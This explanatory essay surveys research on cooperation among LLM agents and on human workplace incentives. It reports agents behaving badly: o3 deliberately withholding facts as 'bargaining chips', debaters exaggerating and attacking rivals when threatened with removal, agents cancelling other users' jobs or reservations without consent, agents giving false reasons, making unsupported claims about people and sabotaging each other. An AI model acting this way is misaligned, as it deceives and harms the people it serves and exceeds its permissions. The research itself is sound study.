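An agent can score badly because its teammates don't answer its requests, or because it asks the wrong agents or forgets to hand in its work. Yadav and colleagues separated these causes by automating half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program sent all the requests and the agents decided whether to answer. In the other, the agents sent the requests and the program answered them truthfully.

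| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Replies automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini did very well once the program answered for them, so they knew how to ask for facts and finish tasks. When the program did the asking, they completed less than a fifth of the benchmark. Yadav and colleagues concluded that these models were withholding information. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, shared readily but was poor at asking.

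The test is better evidence of the models' ability than of their unwillingness to share. When requests were automated, o3-mini fell from 50% to 17% and GPT-5-mini from 39% to 19%, which shouldn't happen if withholding were the only problem. GPT-5-mini answered a larger share of requests (65%, up from 45%) but finished half as many tasks. Both models also left more tasks unfinished when they already had all four facts. The program sent a request to every holder of every missing fact in every round, and the agents may have handled that many requests badly.

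The agents' private notes are further evidence that o3 withheld information deliberately. Yadav and colleagues prompted each agent to write a note on its strategy every turn, then searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding, leverage or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 8% of GPT-5-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's. In one note, o3 called a fact "a great bargaining chip". o3-mini averaged just 27 tasks in its runs, but only 0.1% of its notes contained such phrases, so deliberate withholding explains o3's results much better than o3-mini's.

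Notes like these are imperfect evidence. The required format puts the list of actions before the note, so a note may justify a choice the model had already made. The search also counted "leverage" in any sense.

In another note, o3 planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". Agents keep every fact they send, but this isn't stated in the prompt. The instructions are to use a command to "transfer" information, and agents have to notice from their own list that they still have it. Some of o3's withholding may therefore have come from a belief that it would lose whatever it shared.

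### Hiding the scoreboard, spelling out the steps

The agents were not instructed to care about their own revenue. Each agent saw that figure only on a board that listed every agent's earnings in dollars, with its own line marked. An agent that interpreted the board as a contest would be in the same position as a robot rewarded for its rank, since every useful message it sent would help a rival move up.

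Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies. The first hid the board, public notices, and the agents' record of their own earlier notes. The second replaced the general goal with three explicit steps: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The third paid the sender $1,000 for each fact it shared. The table gives the average number of tasks completed.

| Model | No remedy | Board and notes hidden | Three steps | Bonus |
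|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 162 | 165 | 163 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 112 | 140 | 126 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 133 | 129 | 123 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 118 | 166 | 137 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 117 | 157 | 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 62 | 64 | 75 | 68 |
| o3 | 34 | 42 | 63 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 25 | 19 | 14 |

Hiding the board helped o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which fits the idea that they were competing. But the change removed three things at once, and o3, which wrote the most about bargaining, gained only eight tasks, which could be due to chance.

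Yadav and colleagues interpret the other two columns as showing that explicit steps help models that lack skill, while the bonus helps models that lack willingness. o3 fits this interpretation, since it nearly tripled its output with the bonus, but GPT-5-mini, which they had classed as unwilling, gained more from the three steps than from the bonus. Perhaps GPT-5-mini didn't infer from "maximise the system's revenue" that it should answer its messages.

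What agents can see about each other affects cooperation even when agents aren't scored individually. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of models from different developers to agree on a leader or on whom to remove. No agent had anything to gain from favouring its own model family. When the agents could see each other's model families, they split along those lines, and the groups' success rate fell from 96% to 81%. They also split when shown shuffled labels or arbitrary colours.

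### Paying for messages

The bonus for each fact sent to a teammate was 10% of a task's value. Each task needed four facts, and there was no limit on sending. An agent that sent ten facts to each of its nine teammates would collect $90,000, while an average o3 agent earned about $34,000 from tasks in a whole run without the bonus.

Some models responded to the bonus by sending facts that nobody had asked for. Yadav and colleagues measured helping by the response rate, the number of truthful messages sent as a percentage of requests received. With the bonus, Gemini 2.5 Pro's response rate rose from 108% to 126%, but the number of completed tasks rose only from 161 to 163.

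Yadav and colleagues argue that agents couldn't exploit the bonus because the program cancelled duplicate messages. This stops an agent from being paid twice for sending the same fact to the same teammate, but the agent can still collect $1,000 for a fact the teammate will never use. Unneeded messages did no harm here because agents could read them without giving anything up, which isn't true when agents have limited time and memory.

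Unrequested help can still be useful, though. If all ten agents had sent everything they knew to everyone in the first round, each could have finished both its tasks in every later round, for a total of about 380. The script scored 204 with agents that wait for requests. Punishing all unrequested messages would rule out the better strategy.

A safer bonus would depend on what the listener learns. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards*, trained small models with a bonus of this kind, called CoSIR. Agents see different parts of a table that rates four options on five attributes, and have to find the option with the highest total. A program calculates how likely each agent should think the correct option is, given what that agent knows, and adds up

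−log₂ P(correct option)

over all the agents. The speaker earns the amount by which its message lowers this sum. If a rating raises the probability from 1/4 to 1/2 for two listeners, it is worth two bits, and repeating it is worth nothing. An agent could still invent a rating that happened to point the right way, so a statement earns credit only if it is true and the speaker had evidence for it. Fabrications carry a penalty and every statement has a small cost.

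CoSIR gives each agent individual credit that counts the benefit to teammates, and it did better than a team reward for the final answer. On seven tasks the models hadn't trained on, its lead averaged 3.0 to 3.6 percentage points, depending on the model. CoSIR also rewards agents for asking useful questions and using what they hear, so the lead isn't all due to the sharing bonus. In one task that depends on private facts, Qwen3-8B disclosed 74% of them after training, up from 69%. But a separate review of conversations from three tasks found withholding in 18.7% of the conversations after training, compared with 18.5% before. The method also requires a program that can work out what each fact is worth, which is possible for few real tasks.

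### Only one agent survives

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) made the contest explicit in *The Hunger Game Debate*, whereas Yadav's scoreboard only hinted at one. Four leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4) worked on a question over several rounds, and each could read the others' proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt described a zero-sum game with a single winner and said the loser would be "removed from the platform". The prompt therefore described a reward based on rank, although it also told agents that completing the task came first.

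Another language model scored the debaters for flattery, alarmist language, exaggerated claims about their own work and personal attacks. The combined score rose from 0.25 in an ordinary debate to 1.15 on open-ended research questions, and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. Most of the increase came from exaggerated claims about their own work, followed by alarmist language and then personal attacks. The share of factual claims that held up fell from 28% to 10% on the research questions and from 50% to 26% on the essays.

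The effect was much weaker on questions with a definite answer, where the score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19 and accuracy fell from 24% to 20%. A group of ten models given the same competitive prompt got 23%, so the drop in accuracy may be mostly noise.

Ma and colleagues then added a fair judge, another model that commented on the quality of every proposal after each round. With four debaters, the score for competitive behaviour fell to 0.55 on the research questions and 0.71 on the essays, and factual accuracy on the research questions recovered to 21%. But accuracy on the questions with definite answers halved to 10%. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge made the debaters converge and discouraged the speculative guesses that a hard search needs. The scoring may have contributed to the drop, because it counted any response containing the right answer, which favours debaters that list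 several candidates. A judge that favoured particular debaters regardless of quality mostly produced flattery.

Letting the debaters vote on which proposal was worst also made them less competitive overall, but as the rounds went on, they increasingly used their votes to shift blame onto rivals.

None of this measures helping directly, since a debater can boast and still pass on what it knows. A score that looks cooperative can also make agents compete. In the simulated society of *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), an overseer regularly removes the agent that has deposited the fewest resources in team projects. Every deposit helps the team, but an agent can survive just as well by making sure another agent deposits less than it does.

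### When helping has a cost

*CoopEval* tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four social dilemmas where helping lowers the helper's own score. One is a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the two robots that can clear aisles for each other. In a single round, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time, and it cooperated less in the three-player game.

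Each model had instructions to maximise its own points, so defecting was the correct way to follow them. This makes the result less troubling than Yadav's, where the models had the opposite instructions. Some models do make sacrifices when given a group goal. In *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), five small models spent energy on every word they wrote and earned it back by answering questions. When prompted to maximise the total energy of all agents instead of their own, they began donating energy to revive teammates that had run out, and sometimes shut themselves down by doing so.

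*CoopEval* mainly compares arrangements that make cooperation in a selfish agent's interest. Contracts work as they did in Cleanup, except that the agents write the proposals themselves and vote on them. A mediator is a program that chooses an agent's move if the agent delegates to it. In the example of the two robots, the mediator could choose to clear for both robots if both delegate, and to carry for a robot that delegates alone. A robot then never earns less by delegating than by carrying, and it earns two parcels instead of one if the other robot delegates too.

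In the table, 0% means everyone defects and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which users keep switching to the models that earn the most.

| Arrangement | Average payoff, all six models | After switching |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' past partners shown | 23% | – |
| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 32% | – |
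| Repeated rounds with the same partner | 59% | 99% |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% |
| Contract | 80% | 100% |

Each of these arrangements can in theory sustain full cooperation, but the models handled reputation badly, cooperating less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Contracts produced the highest total payoff for the group but divided it unevenly. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 114% of the fully cooperative payoff, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 56%.

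When the models explained why they cooperated, they mostly cited their own gain. Contracts and mediators are meant to make cooperation serve each model's interest, but this means the cooperation will probably last only as long as the contract or mediator is in place.

### Did earlier training cause the habit?

Training may explain why o3 withholds information. If its developers rewarded it for solving problems alone, it was never rewarded for answering a colleague. This is a conjecture, because although models trained on their own payoffs do learn to defect in bargaining games, nobody has measured how one model's sharing of free information changes during training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, shared almost everything, so training a model to reason can't be enough to cause withholding.

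The success of the bonus also does not show why o3 had withheld information. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) points out that a change in payoffs can alter an agent's behaviour through what it expects to gain as well as through any concern for others. o3 could have started sharing for $1,000 a message whether it had been indifferent to its teammates, had wanted to rank first, or had thought it would lose the facts it sent. Running the task at successive stages of one model's training, with a prompt stating that senders keep their copies, would distinguish between some of these explanations.

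Nobody appears to have repeated the free-sharing experiment on models from late 2026. The closest recent studies use games in which players give something up by cooperating, and their results depend heavily on the model. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), Claude 4.6 kept cooperating with generous partners through the final round, GPT-5.2 reliably defected at the end, and Gemini 3 did either, depending on the circumstances. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), most of the open models cooperated more than people did over many rounds. A Qwen model cooperated every time, while people cooperated 56% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones.

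Yadav's agents were all copies of one model, though their prompt didn't mention it. Knowing this may not have helped. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told agents how similar they were to the other players. In a public-goods game, only Gemini cooperated at high rates once the similarity reached 60%, while Claude stopped cooperating altogether.

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) tests the newest models in these studies, using a game in which a group has to pay enough into a common pool to reach a target. Most models paid less when more of their partners were copies of Grok 4.20, which pays generously. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 stopped paying once the pool reached its target, when more money would have achieved nothing. GPT-5.6 Luna paid less from the start, while the group still needed the money.

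## Agents that each act for a different user

Yadav's agents withheld facts even though they were instructed to serve one group. Agents that work for different people don't start with a common goal. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) lists products that already deal with outsiders on a user's behalf, such as Pine AI, which disputes bills by phone. When two such agents share a calendar or a budget, helping can mean giving up something their own user asked for, or doing work for the other agent's user.

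*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) measures how well groups of such agents do. Its 77 scenarios cover four settings: a compute budget, a clinic calendar, a group order or booking, and a software release queue. In each, the paper compares a team, in which every user has a separate agent and the agents can message each other, with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The models are Anthropic's Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and GPT-5.6-terra, and Qwen3.8-max. Each setting tests two to five of them, usually with at least 20 runs of each scenario.

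In the compute setting, each agent hears only from its own user, who asks at the end how many of that user's jobs finished. This question resembles a reward for the agent's own output, although nobody trained the agents on these tasks or gave them scores.

### A budget that runs out before the jobs finish

In one compute scenario, Nadia has 40 test runs for a launch review on Monday. Viktor wants ten experiments for a paper, though the later ones add less. Omar has 40 routine checks and tells his agent to drop as many as it needs to. Rosa's two-stage build can wait until Friday. Together the jobs need 288 million tokens, but the shared budget is 100 million. All the jobs start automatically, and at their planned speeds they would use up the budget in a little over five hours. Each user's work takes about fifteen hours, so almost nothing gets finished if nobody steps in.

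An agent helps here by cancelling its own jobs, but one agent withdrawing isn't enough. If Rosa's agent withdraws, the others still need 198 million tokens. If Omar's withdraws too, Nadia and Viktor still need 126 million, and the budget runs out before their jobs finish. The remaining jobs fit only after a further cut, such as Viktor's agent giving up five of his ten experiments. This resembles the rovers' problem, because an early sacrifice achieves little until others make sacrifices too.

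Averaged over 25 scenarios, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the value of the best possible plan, against 64% for an Opus 5 coordinator. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 12% and 32%. When teams couldn't send messages, Opus 5 teams achieved 7% and Sonnet 5 teams 2%. But with every model except Opus 5, the team did better than the coordinator in three to seven of the 25 scenarios.

The share of agents that ever took any action dropped from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen with Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% with GPT-5.6-sol. The average number of active agents fell from 2.6 to 1.6 with Sonnet 5 but rose slightly, from 3.3 to 4, with GPT-5.6-sol. The extra agents mostly added jobs that nobody managed. The larger teams also had different scenarios, so team size may not fully explain the drop.

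The system let any agent cancel any job. GPT and Qwen agents stopped other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, depending on the model. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Sonnet 5 judged whether the owner had consented, and nobody checked its judgments against people's. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because an agent had finally reduced the demand. But that agent did so by imposing a loss on another user without asking.

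### Deciding who gives way

Paliskara and colleagues then added a team lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own. In some versions only the lead could change jobs, and in others it could only advise. Every version beat the leaderless team at every team size, by 13 to 57 percentage points. When the lead was also told to rank jobs strictly by value, teams serving four or eight users beat the coordinator, but teams serving sixteen did not.

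Some of that advantage over the coordinator probably comes from the wording. Every lead was told to put the budget "where it does the most good per token", while the coordinator was told "Do your best for everyone". The comparison with the leaderless team is more informative. With a lead, the users still had separate agents and the lead still had to ask them for details, but the teams did much better because one agent had the job of deciding.

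A lead was less useful in the release queue, where four programmers each want a fix included before a release closes. Every fix must first pass automated tests. In the hardest scenario, one machine has 105 minutes to run 130 minutes of tests, so the best plan drops the least important fix. The table shows the value released in that scenario as a share of the best plan's value.

| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
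|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team that knows the release manager's priority order | 97% | 67% |
| Same, and the last fix in the order must stand down | 83% | 95% |
| Lead, priority order and last fix dropped | 95% | 96% |

The last three rows rest on four or five runs per model, so the differences among them may be noise. The comparison with the coordinator also favors them, because the coordinator had to work out the order from the users' messages. Still, a lead with no guidance made things worse, and Opus 5 teams that knew the order did very well without a lead. Telling the lead to rank fixes by value, without giving it the order, didn't reliably help. These teams lacked a settled answer about whose fix should wait.

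### A daughter's phone call

The clinic is fully booked, so to fit in an urgent patient, an agent has to move somebody's routine appointment to another slot. One urgent patient, Dennis Ashfold, takes the blood thinner warfarin and needs a blood test on the day he starts any drug that interacts with it. In the "assembled" version, he rings and explains that a dentist has just put him on such a drug. In the "scattered" version, he rings only to move next week's test. Later his daughter rings a different agent about her inhaler and happens to mention the dentist's prescription. Her agent can help Dennis only by acting on information about a patient other than its caller.

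The table gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, with anyone displaced also rebooked.

| Model | Assembled: coordinator / team | Scattered: coordinator / team | Gap, assembled → scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 83.3% / 71.1% | 84.6% / 70.2% | 12.2 → 14.4 |
| Sonnet 5 | 88.7% / 85.2% | 59.6% / 44.8% | 3.5 → 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 96.8% / 92.8% | 92.6% / 56.9% | 4.0 → 35.7 |
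| GPT-5.6-terra | 89.9% / 89.6% | 70.2% / 44.9% | 0.3 → 25.3 |
| Qwen3.8-max | 92.1% / 82.5% | 76.3% / 67.9% | 9.6 → 8.4 |

Scattering the facts explains most of the GPT teams' shortfall and much of Sonnet 5's, but very little of Opus 5's or Qwen's. The records of individual patients fit this. Opus 5 teams failed 1,034 of the 4,180 urgent patients in the scattered scenarios. For 80% of those patients, at least one agent had every relevant fact by the end of the morning, and for 57%, the agent that last dealt with the patient already had them all. Opus 5 teams usually failed by booking a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In Sonnet 5 teams, a single agent had all the facts for only 47% of the patients they failed, and most of those patients got a place on a waiting list, self-care advice or a referral to the emergency department.

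Letting agents message each other didn't fix this. On the runs that both kinds of team completed, Opus 5 teams that could send messages succeeded with 69.5% of patients, against 81.0% for teams that couldn't. Both kinds of team could read shared patient notes, which carried some of the same information.

Paliskara and colleagues improved results substantially by adding three instructions. An agent may give an urgent patient only a same-day visit, must book it before ending the call, and must act on what it hears about any patient, even one who isn't on the line. Across both versions, success rose from 70.5% to 95.3% for Opus 5 teams and from 65.3% to 91.8% for Sonnet 5 teams. The coordinators scored 84.3% and 74.2% without these instructions, so the result doesn't show that teams are better.

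The rule about acting on what you hear mattered for Sonnet 5. When the researchers replaced it with advice to stop searching for open slots and move a routine visit instead, success was 82.9%. Opus 5 succeeded 94% to 95% of the time with every set of instructions they tried. All the sets included the stricter booking rule, which fits the finding that Opus 5's agents usually had the facts and didn't act on them.

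### Orders placed before the message arrives

In the group orders and bookings, one user makes a particular request, which is sometimes generous, such as paying more than an even share so that others pay less. Opus 5 teams honoured the request 44% of the time and Sonnet 5 teams 37%, while their coordinators honoured it 88% and 75% of the time, respectively.

Across four models, the requesting user's agent had either sent the request to the agent placing the order or was placing the order itself in 94–99% of completed orders. But an agent receives messages only after it finishes its current turn, and the request had arrived in time in only 47–67% of cases. The final order satisfied the request 56–68% of the time when it had arrived in time, and 19–36% of the time when it hadn't.

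The researchers reran failed cases to test remedies. With no remedy, 45.5% of the reruns succeeded for Opus 5 and 30.3% for Sonnet 5. Letting only a lead place the order made almost no difference (47.4% and 29.4%). Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages raised success to 73.1% and 62.3%. In new runs, house rules against ordering early and changing other people's items raised success to 58% and 61%, still well short of the coordinators, so written instructions helped less here than in the clinic.

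### Loyalty, split information and decisions nobody owns

Loyalty to one user poorly explains the agents' behavior in the clinic, even though it is the most obvious explanation. An agent that cared only about its own patient would have readily taken someone else's slot, but Opus 5's agents were reluctant to, just as they never touched other users' compute jobs. The instructions that fixed the problem left each agent with its own caller, so answering to one user doesn't have to stop an agent from helping another agent's user.

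The clinic is a gentle test of loyalty, however, because its agents are closer to colleagues than to rival representatives. Their prompts describe them as desks in one clinic, all following a procedure that gives urgent slots to the sickest patients. The release queue is a somewhat harder test, since dropping the last fix leaves one user with nothing that night. Agents did drop it when they had the release manager's order to follow.

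An agent's loyalty to its user does more damage when no arrangement suits everyone and nobody has said who should give way. In *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026), personal agents had to assign work for four colleagues. Two of the colleagues had privately said they wouldn't work with a third, Bob, because he had harassed them, but one of them had to. Most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither woman's agent would concede. Of 135 open-weight agents that tried to avoid Bob, 107 gave false or misleading reasons. It's hard to call the refusal to concede a failure to help, since conceding would have put the agent's own user beside a harasser. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents with incompatible instructions sabotaged one another's work, although one newer model nearly always reached a truce.

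Splitting information among agents can do harm even when their loyalties don't conflict. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the decisive facts among them. Most models' groups chose correctly 17–36% of the time, while a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), where assistants with private calendars had to schedule meetings, the problem was that agents left out information. GPT-5.4 Mini mentioned its own burdens or constraints 6.3% of the time, compared with 29.2% for other models. When some appointments were more burdensome to move than others, it also shared the burden least evenly. Sending more messages didn't predict better schedules.

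The unread-message check is the clearest evidence in *Worse Together* on the effect of information being split between agents, because it didn't change which user each agent acted for or give any agent new authority. The instruction to act on what you hear is harder to interpret, because it gets a fact to the right patient's record but also makes the agent that heard the fact responsible for booking the appointment.

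The compute budget example best supports the third explanation, that nobody was responsible for the joint decision. Everyone could see the shared budget and the list of jobs, and users such as Rosa had offered to wait, but no agent was assigned to combine the offers. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) reports a similar failure among agents with one shared goal, where loyalty to different users can't be the cause. A manager agent and eight coding agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught by the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than the share caught by a program that a single agent wrote.

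The average gap across models shrank by 84% once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the danger and tried to fix it. Putting one coder in charge of safety closed the gap on average, but not reliably for every model. Peer review had little effect. In a second task, a news recommender, these behaviours explained less of the gap.

*Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (Naumov and Tao, 2025) proves that a group can avoid diffused responsibility, as the paper formally defines it, only if one agent makes the decision alone. Different agents can still make different decisions. The clinic's instructions gave each patient's booking to whichever agent learned that it was urgent, and no agent ran the whole calendar.

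### When people's agents share a system

A lead works only if everyone's agents accept its decisions. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents of independent users, points out that nobody in such a group has the authority to settle a disagreement. Handing everything to one coordinator also puts privacy at risk, since in the group dinner it could read everyone's health notes. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that leading models serving several people failed to keep their priorities stable when the users' goals conflicted, and committed more privacy violations as interactions went on.

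Whoever runs the shared system can often do more than any one user. A clinic can say who must act on news about a patient, a release manager can publish an order, and an ordering service can hold a purchase until the agent has read its messages. The operator can also require an owner's consent before an agent cancels a reservation or job. Taraz and colleagues describe a case from August 2026 in which a man asked whether his agent could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and the agent cancelled another member's reservation. A consent rule would have prevented that. On the compute cluster, the same rule would also have blocked the cancellations that were associated with higher scores, so the cluster would still need a way to decide whose jobs come first.

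Users can help by telling their agents what they are willing to give up, as Rosa did, but they should be careful about trusting what agents say other people want. In the group orders and bookings, an Opus 5 judge found that Opus 5 agents made at least one unsupported claim about a person in 58% of team runs, and Sonnet 5 agents in 53%. If an agent reports that a colleague doesn't mind waiting, it's worth asking the colleague.

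## Human teams and people working with AI assistants

Employers had to choose between individual and team rewards long before anyone trained artificial agents. Individual contributions are also harder for them to measure than for the designer of a simulator, because they can't replay last month with one employee removed. Workers know this, and they remember who has helped them.

### Helping a rival for promotion

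Lazear (1989), in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*, studied workplaces where pay depends on how workers compare with each other, such as when two colleagues compete for one promotion. A worker who helps the other makes a rival look better, and sabotaging the rival can improve a worker's chances just as good work can. The temptations to withhold help and to sabotage grow with the pay gap between winner and loser. Lazear concluded that narrowing the gap somewhat is efficient, even though better workers may resent it.

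Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, a working paper, built a model that compares this contest with other kinds of pay. Two workers divide their effort between their own jobs and helping each other. The one with the better rating wins a promotion worth p. Each also keeps a fraction i of their own output (a piece rate) and a fraction g of the pair's total output (profit sharing). The supervisor can't always tell who deserves credit for help, and s measures how well the supervisor does. The worker who received the help gets all the credit if s is 0, the two split it equally if s is 1, and the helper gets it all if s is 2. When the two are level, an extra unit of help changes the helper's expected pay by

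g − (1 − s) × p.

With no profit sharing and s at 0, this is −p, so helping costs the worker money, as it did under ranking reward in the warehouse. The piece rate, a form of own-output reward, doesn't appear in the formula, but it can still discourage help if helping uses the same energy as the worker's own job, because the worker then has a reason to save that energy for the work that pays.

A contest can even encourage helping if the supervisor notices the help, because the second term turns positive when s is above 1. Drago and Garvey cite a 1956 study of General Electric's management training programme, in which Whyte concluded that trainees had to cooperate better than their rivals to win.

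Itoh (1991), in *Incentives to Help in Multi-Agent Situations*, asked when an employer should pay workers for each other's results. In the model, each worker chooses how hard to work and how much to help, and the employer sets the pay scheme to influence both choices. Itoh found that the employer should aim for either strict specialisation or substantial teamwork, not a small amount of help between workers.

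A simple example suggests why. Suppose a worker cares how many hours they work but not how those hours are divided, and earns 10% of the value of their own output. The employer adds 2% of a colleague's output to encourage helping. The worker will now help only when an hour of help adds more than five times as much value as an hour of their own work. If such chances are rare, the extra 2% produces almost no help but makes the worker's pay depend on the colleague's luck. Most people dislike that risk, so the employer would have to pay them more to accept it. The employer could save money by paying nothing for the colleague's results, or get some help by paying a much larger share.

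### Who lends their tools

Drago and Garvey tested their model with a 1988 survey of non-supervisory employees at 23 Australian workplaces. About 41% of the employees returned a usable questionnaire, and most of them worked in manufacturing. The main analysis covers 723 people in 82 workgroups. To measure helping, Drago and Garvey asked employees about their fellow workers rather than themselves. The question was how often those workers refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery, and 56% answered "never".

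No company records showed how much a promotion was worth, so Drago and Garvey estimated it. They predicted the pay of each member of a group from schooling, job tenure, occupation and similar facts. They then calculated the average excess among members who earned more than predicted, and multiplied it by the share of the group who did.

Workers in groups with larger prizes reported more refusals. Among groups with longer-serving members, raising the prize from about $30 to $63 a week lowered the predicted chance that a worker would say refusals never happened from 51.5% to 41.6%. The drop was larger where jobs were varied and smaller in groups that often met their supervisor to discuss targets, perhaps because those supervisors could see who was helping. With both of these effects included, the chance fell only to 47.3%.

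Workers in groups with larger prizes seem to have worked harder for themselves while helping each other less. In the survey, they were absent less often, and unequal pay by itself had no clear effect on helping. These findings don't support the alternative explanation that large pay gaps made workers resentful and less willing to do anything extra.

In the working paper, piece rates did no harm, and groups with more workers on piece rates lent their tools more readily, though only if members had been in their jobs for a long time. Drago and Garvey's explanation is that people who expect to work together for years can trade favours. If each lends the other a tool, both produce and earn more. Rivals for a promotion can't benefit in this way, because if they help each other equally, neither gets ahead.

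Profit sharing and employee shareholding did worse than the model predicts. In groups with newer members, these schemes were associated with less lending, which Drago and Garvey suspected was free-riding. In groups with longer-serving members, they made no difference. The published article, Drago and Garvey (1998), concludes more cautiously that piece rates and profit sharing seem to have little effect on helping. The finding on promotion held up, and in the working paper it also held in a comparison of groups within the same workplace.

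These are still correlations. An employer may offer large prizes because helping matters little in that line of work, which would produce the same pattern. Lending a wrench also takes little effort, and piece rates might discourage people more from doing a favour that takes a whole afternoon.

### Two kinds of commission

Individual commission is an own-output reward, but salespeople at the same counter share customers, so when one closes a sale, the others usually can't sell to that customer. The commission then works partly like a ranking reward, and a salesperson who passes a customer to a colleague who knows the product better gives up the commission.

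*Compensation and Peer Effects in Competing Sales Teams* (Chan, Li and Pierce, 2014) used department-store sales data to compare teams on individual and team pay. It found that the pay scheme affected whether salespeople helped or competed with their colleagues, and how they used discounts in response to those colleagues. Having a mix of strong and weak salespeople improved a team's results under team pay and hurt them under individual pay. One likely reason is that strong salespeople on team pay gain by helping weaker colleagues make a sale, while those on individual pay gain by making the sale themselves.

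*Examining Salesperson Effort Allocation in Teams* describes a later field experiment with 116 salespeople at 29 booths in a Chinese department store. Each booth employed four people, two per shift, and paid them either individual commission or a share of the booth's revenue. The researchers assigned people to shifts at random, so chance decided whether someone worked with a strong or weak colleague.

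As the gap in ability between two paired salespeople widened, both made less effort under individual commission but, judging by the sales figures, more under revenue sharing. The increase under revenue sharing is the opposite of what the free-riding objection predicts, since a weak salesperson with a strong partner has the best opportunity to coast. The researchers attribute the pattern to social preferences, meaning that people care about both their own pay and how their results compare with a colleague's.

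The researchers randomised the partners but not the pay, so booths that shared revenue may have differed in other ways. Sales figures also can't fully separate effort from help. A weak salesperson might sell more next to a strong partner because the partner is helping.

*Team incentives and performance* describes an experiment that did randomise pay. A retail chain with 193 shops and 1,300 employees gave a team bonus to randomly chosen shops. Sales and the number of customers served both rose by 3%. Each dollar of bonus brought in $3.80 in sales and $2.10 in profit. The remaining shops caught up when the chain extended the bonus to them.

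The average shop had about seven employees, so an equal split would leave each with only about a seventh of what their own extra work earned. In the analysis, peer pressure did little to overcome free-riding. The bonus seems to have worked anyway because each employee's effort made the others more productive. The control shops had no bonus, so the experiment doesn't show whether an individual bonus would have done better.

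Zhang, Li and Balachander (2024) found in *What's Better for Motivating Salespeople* that the choice between group and individual pay depends on the strength of the brand the salespeople represent, so the better choice may differ even between counters in one store.

### Newcomers write more code, veterans review it

In an open-source software project, anyone can propose a change by opening a pull request. Experienced contributors review it, ask for corrections and decide whether to accept it. Each pull request contains one or more commits, which are saved pieces of work. A review helps the author and protects the project, but it doesn't add to the reviewer's commit count.

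In *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers*, Xu, Medappa and colleagues (2025) studied what happened to this arrangement after GitHub launched Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code, in June 2021. The preview version officially supported five programming languages, including Python and JavaScript. The researchers followed 2,755 projects owned by Microsoft, whose contributors were likely to have early access, from a year before the launch to a year after. They compared changes in projects that used the supported languages with changes in projects that used others, such as Java and C.

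Projects in the supported languages added 17.7% more lines of code than the comparison projects and had 4.3% more pull requests. For a given number of pull requests, contributors also made 2.4% more commits after submitting their work. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the code people first submitted was getting worse.

They then divided 1,699 contributors into four groups by how many commits each had made before the launch. The table gives the estimated changes.

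| Earlier activity | Commits | Pull requests | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least active quarter | +43.5% | +17.7% | +1.0% |
| Second quarter | +11.8% | +7.9% | +1.2% |
| Third quarter | −3.7% | +3.8% | −0.7% |
| Most active quarter | −19% | +6.7% | +6.5% |

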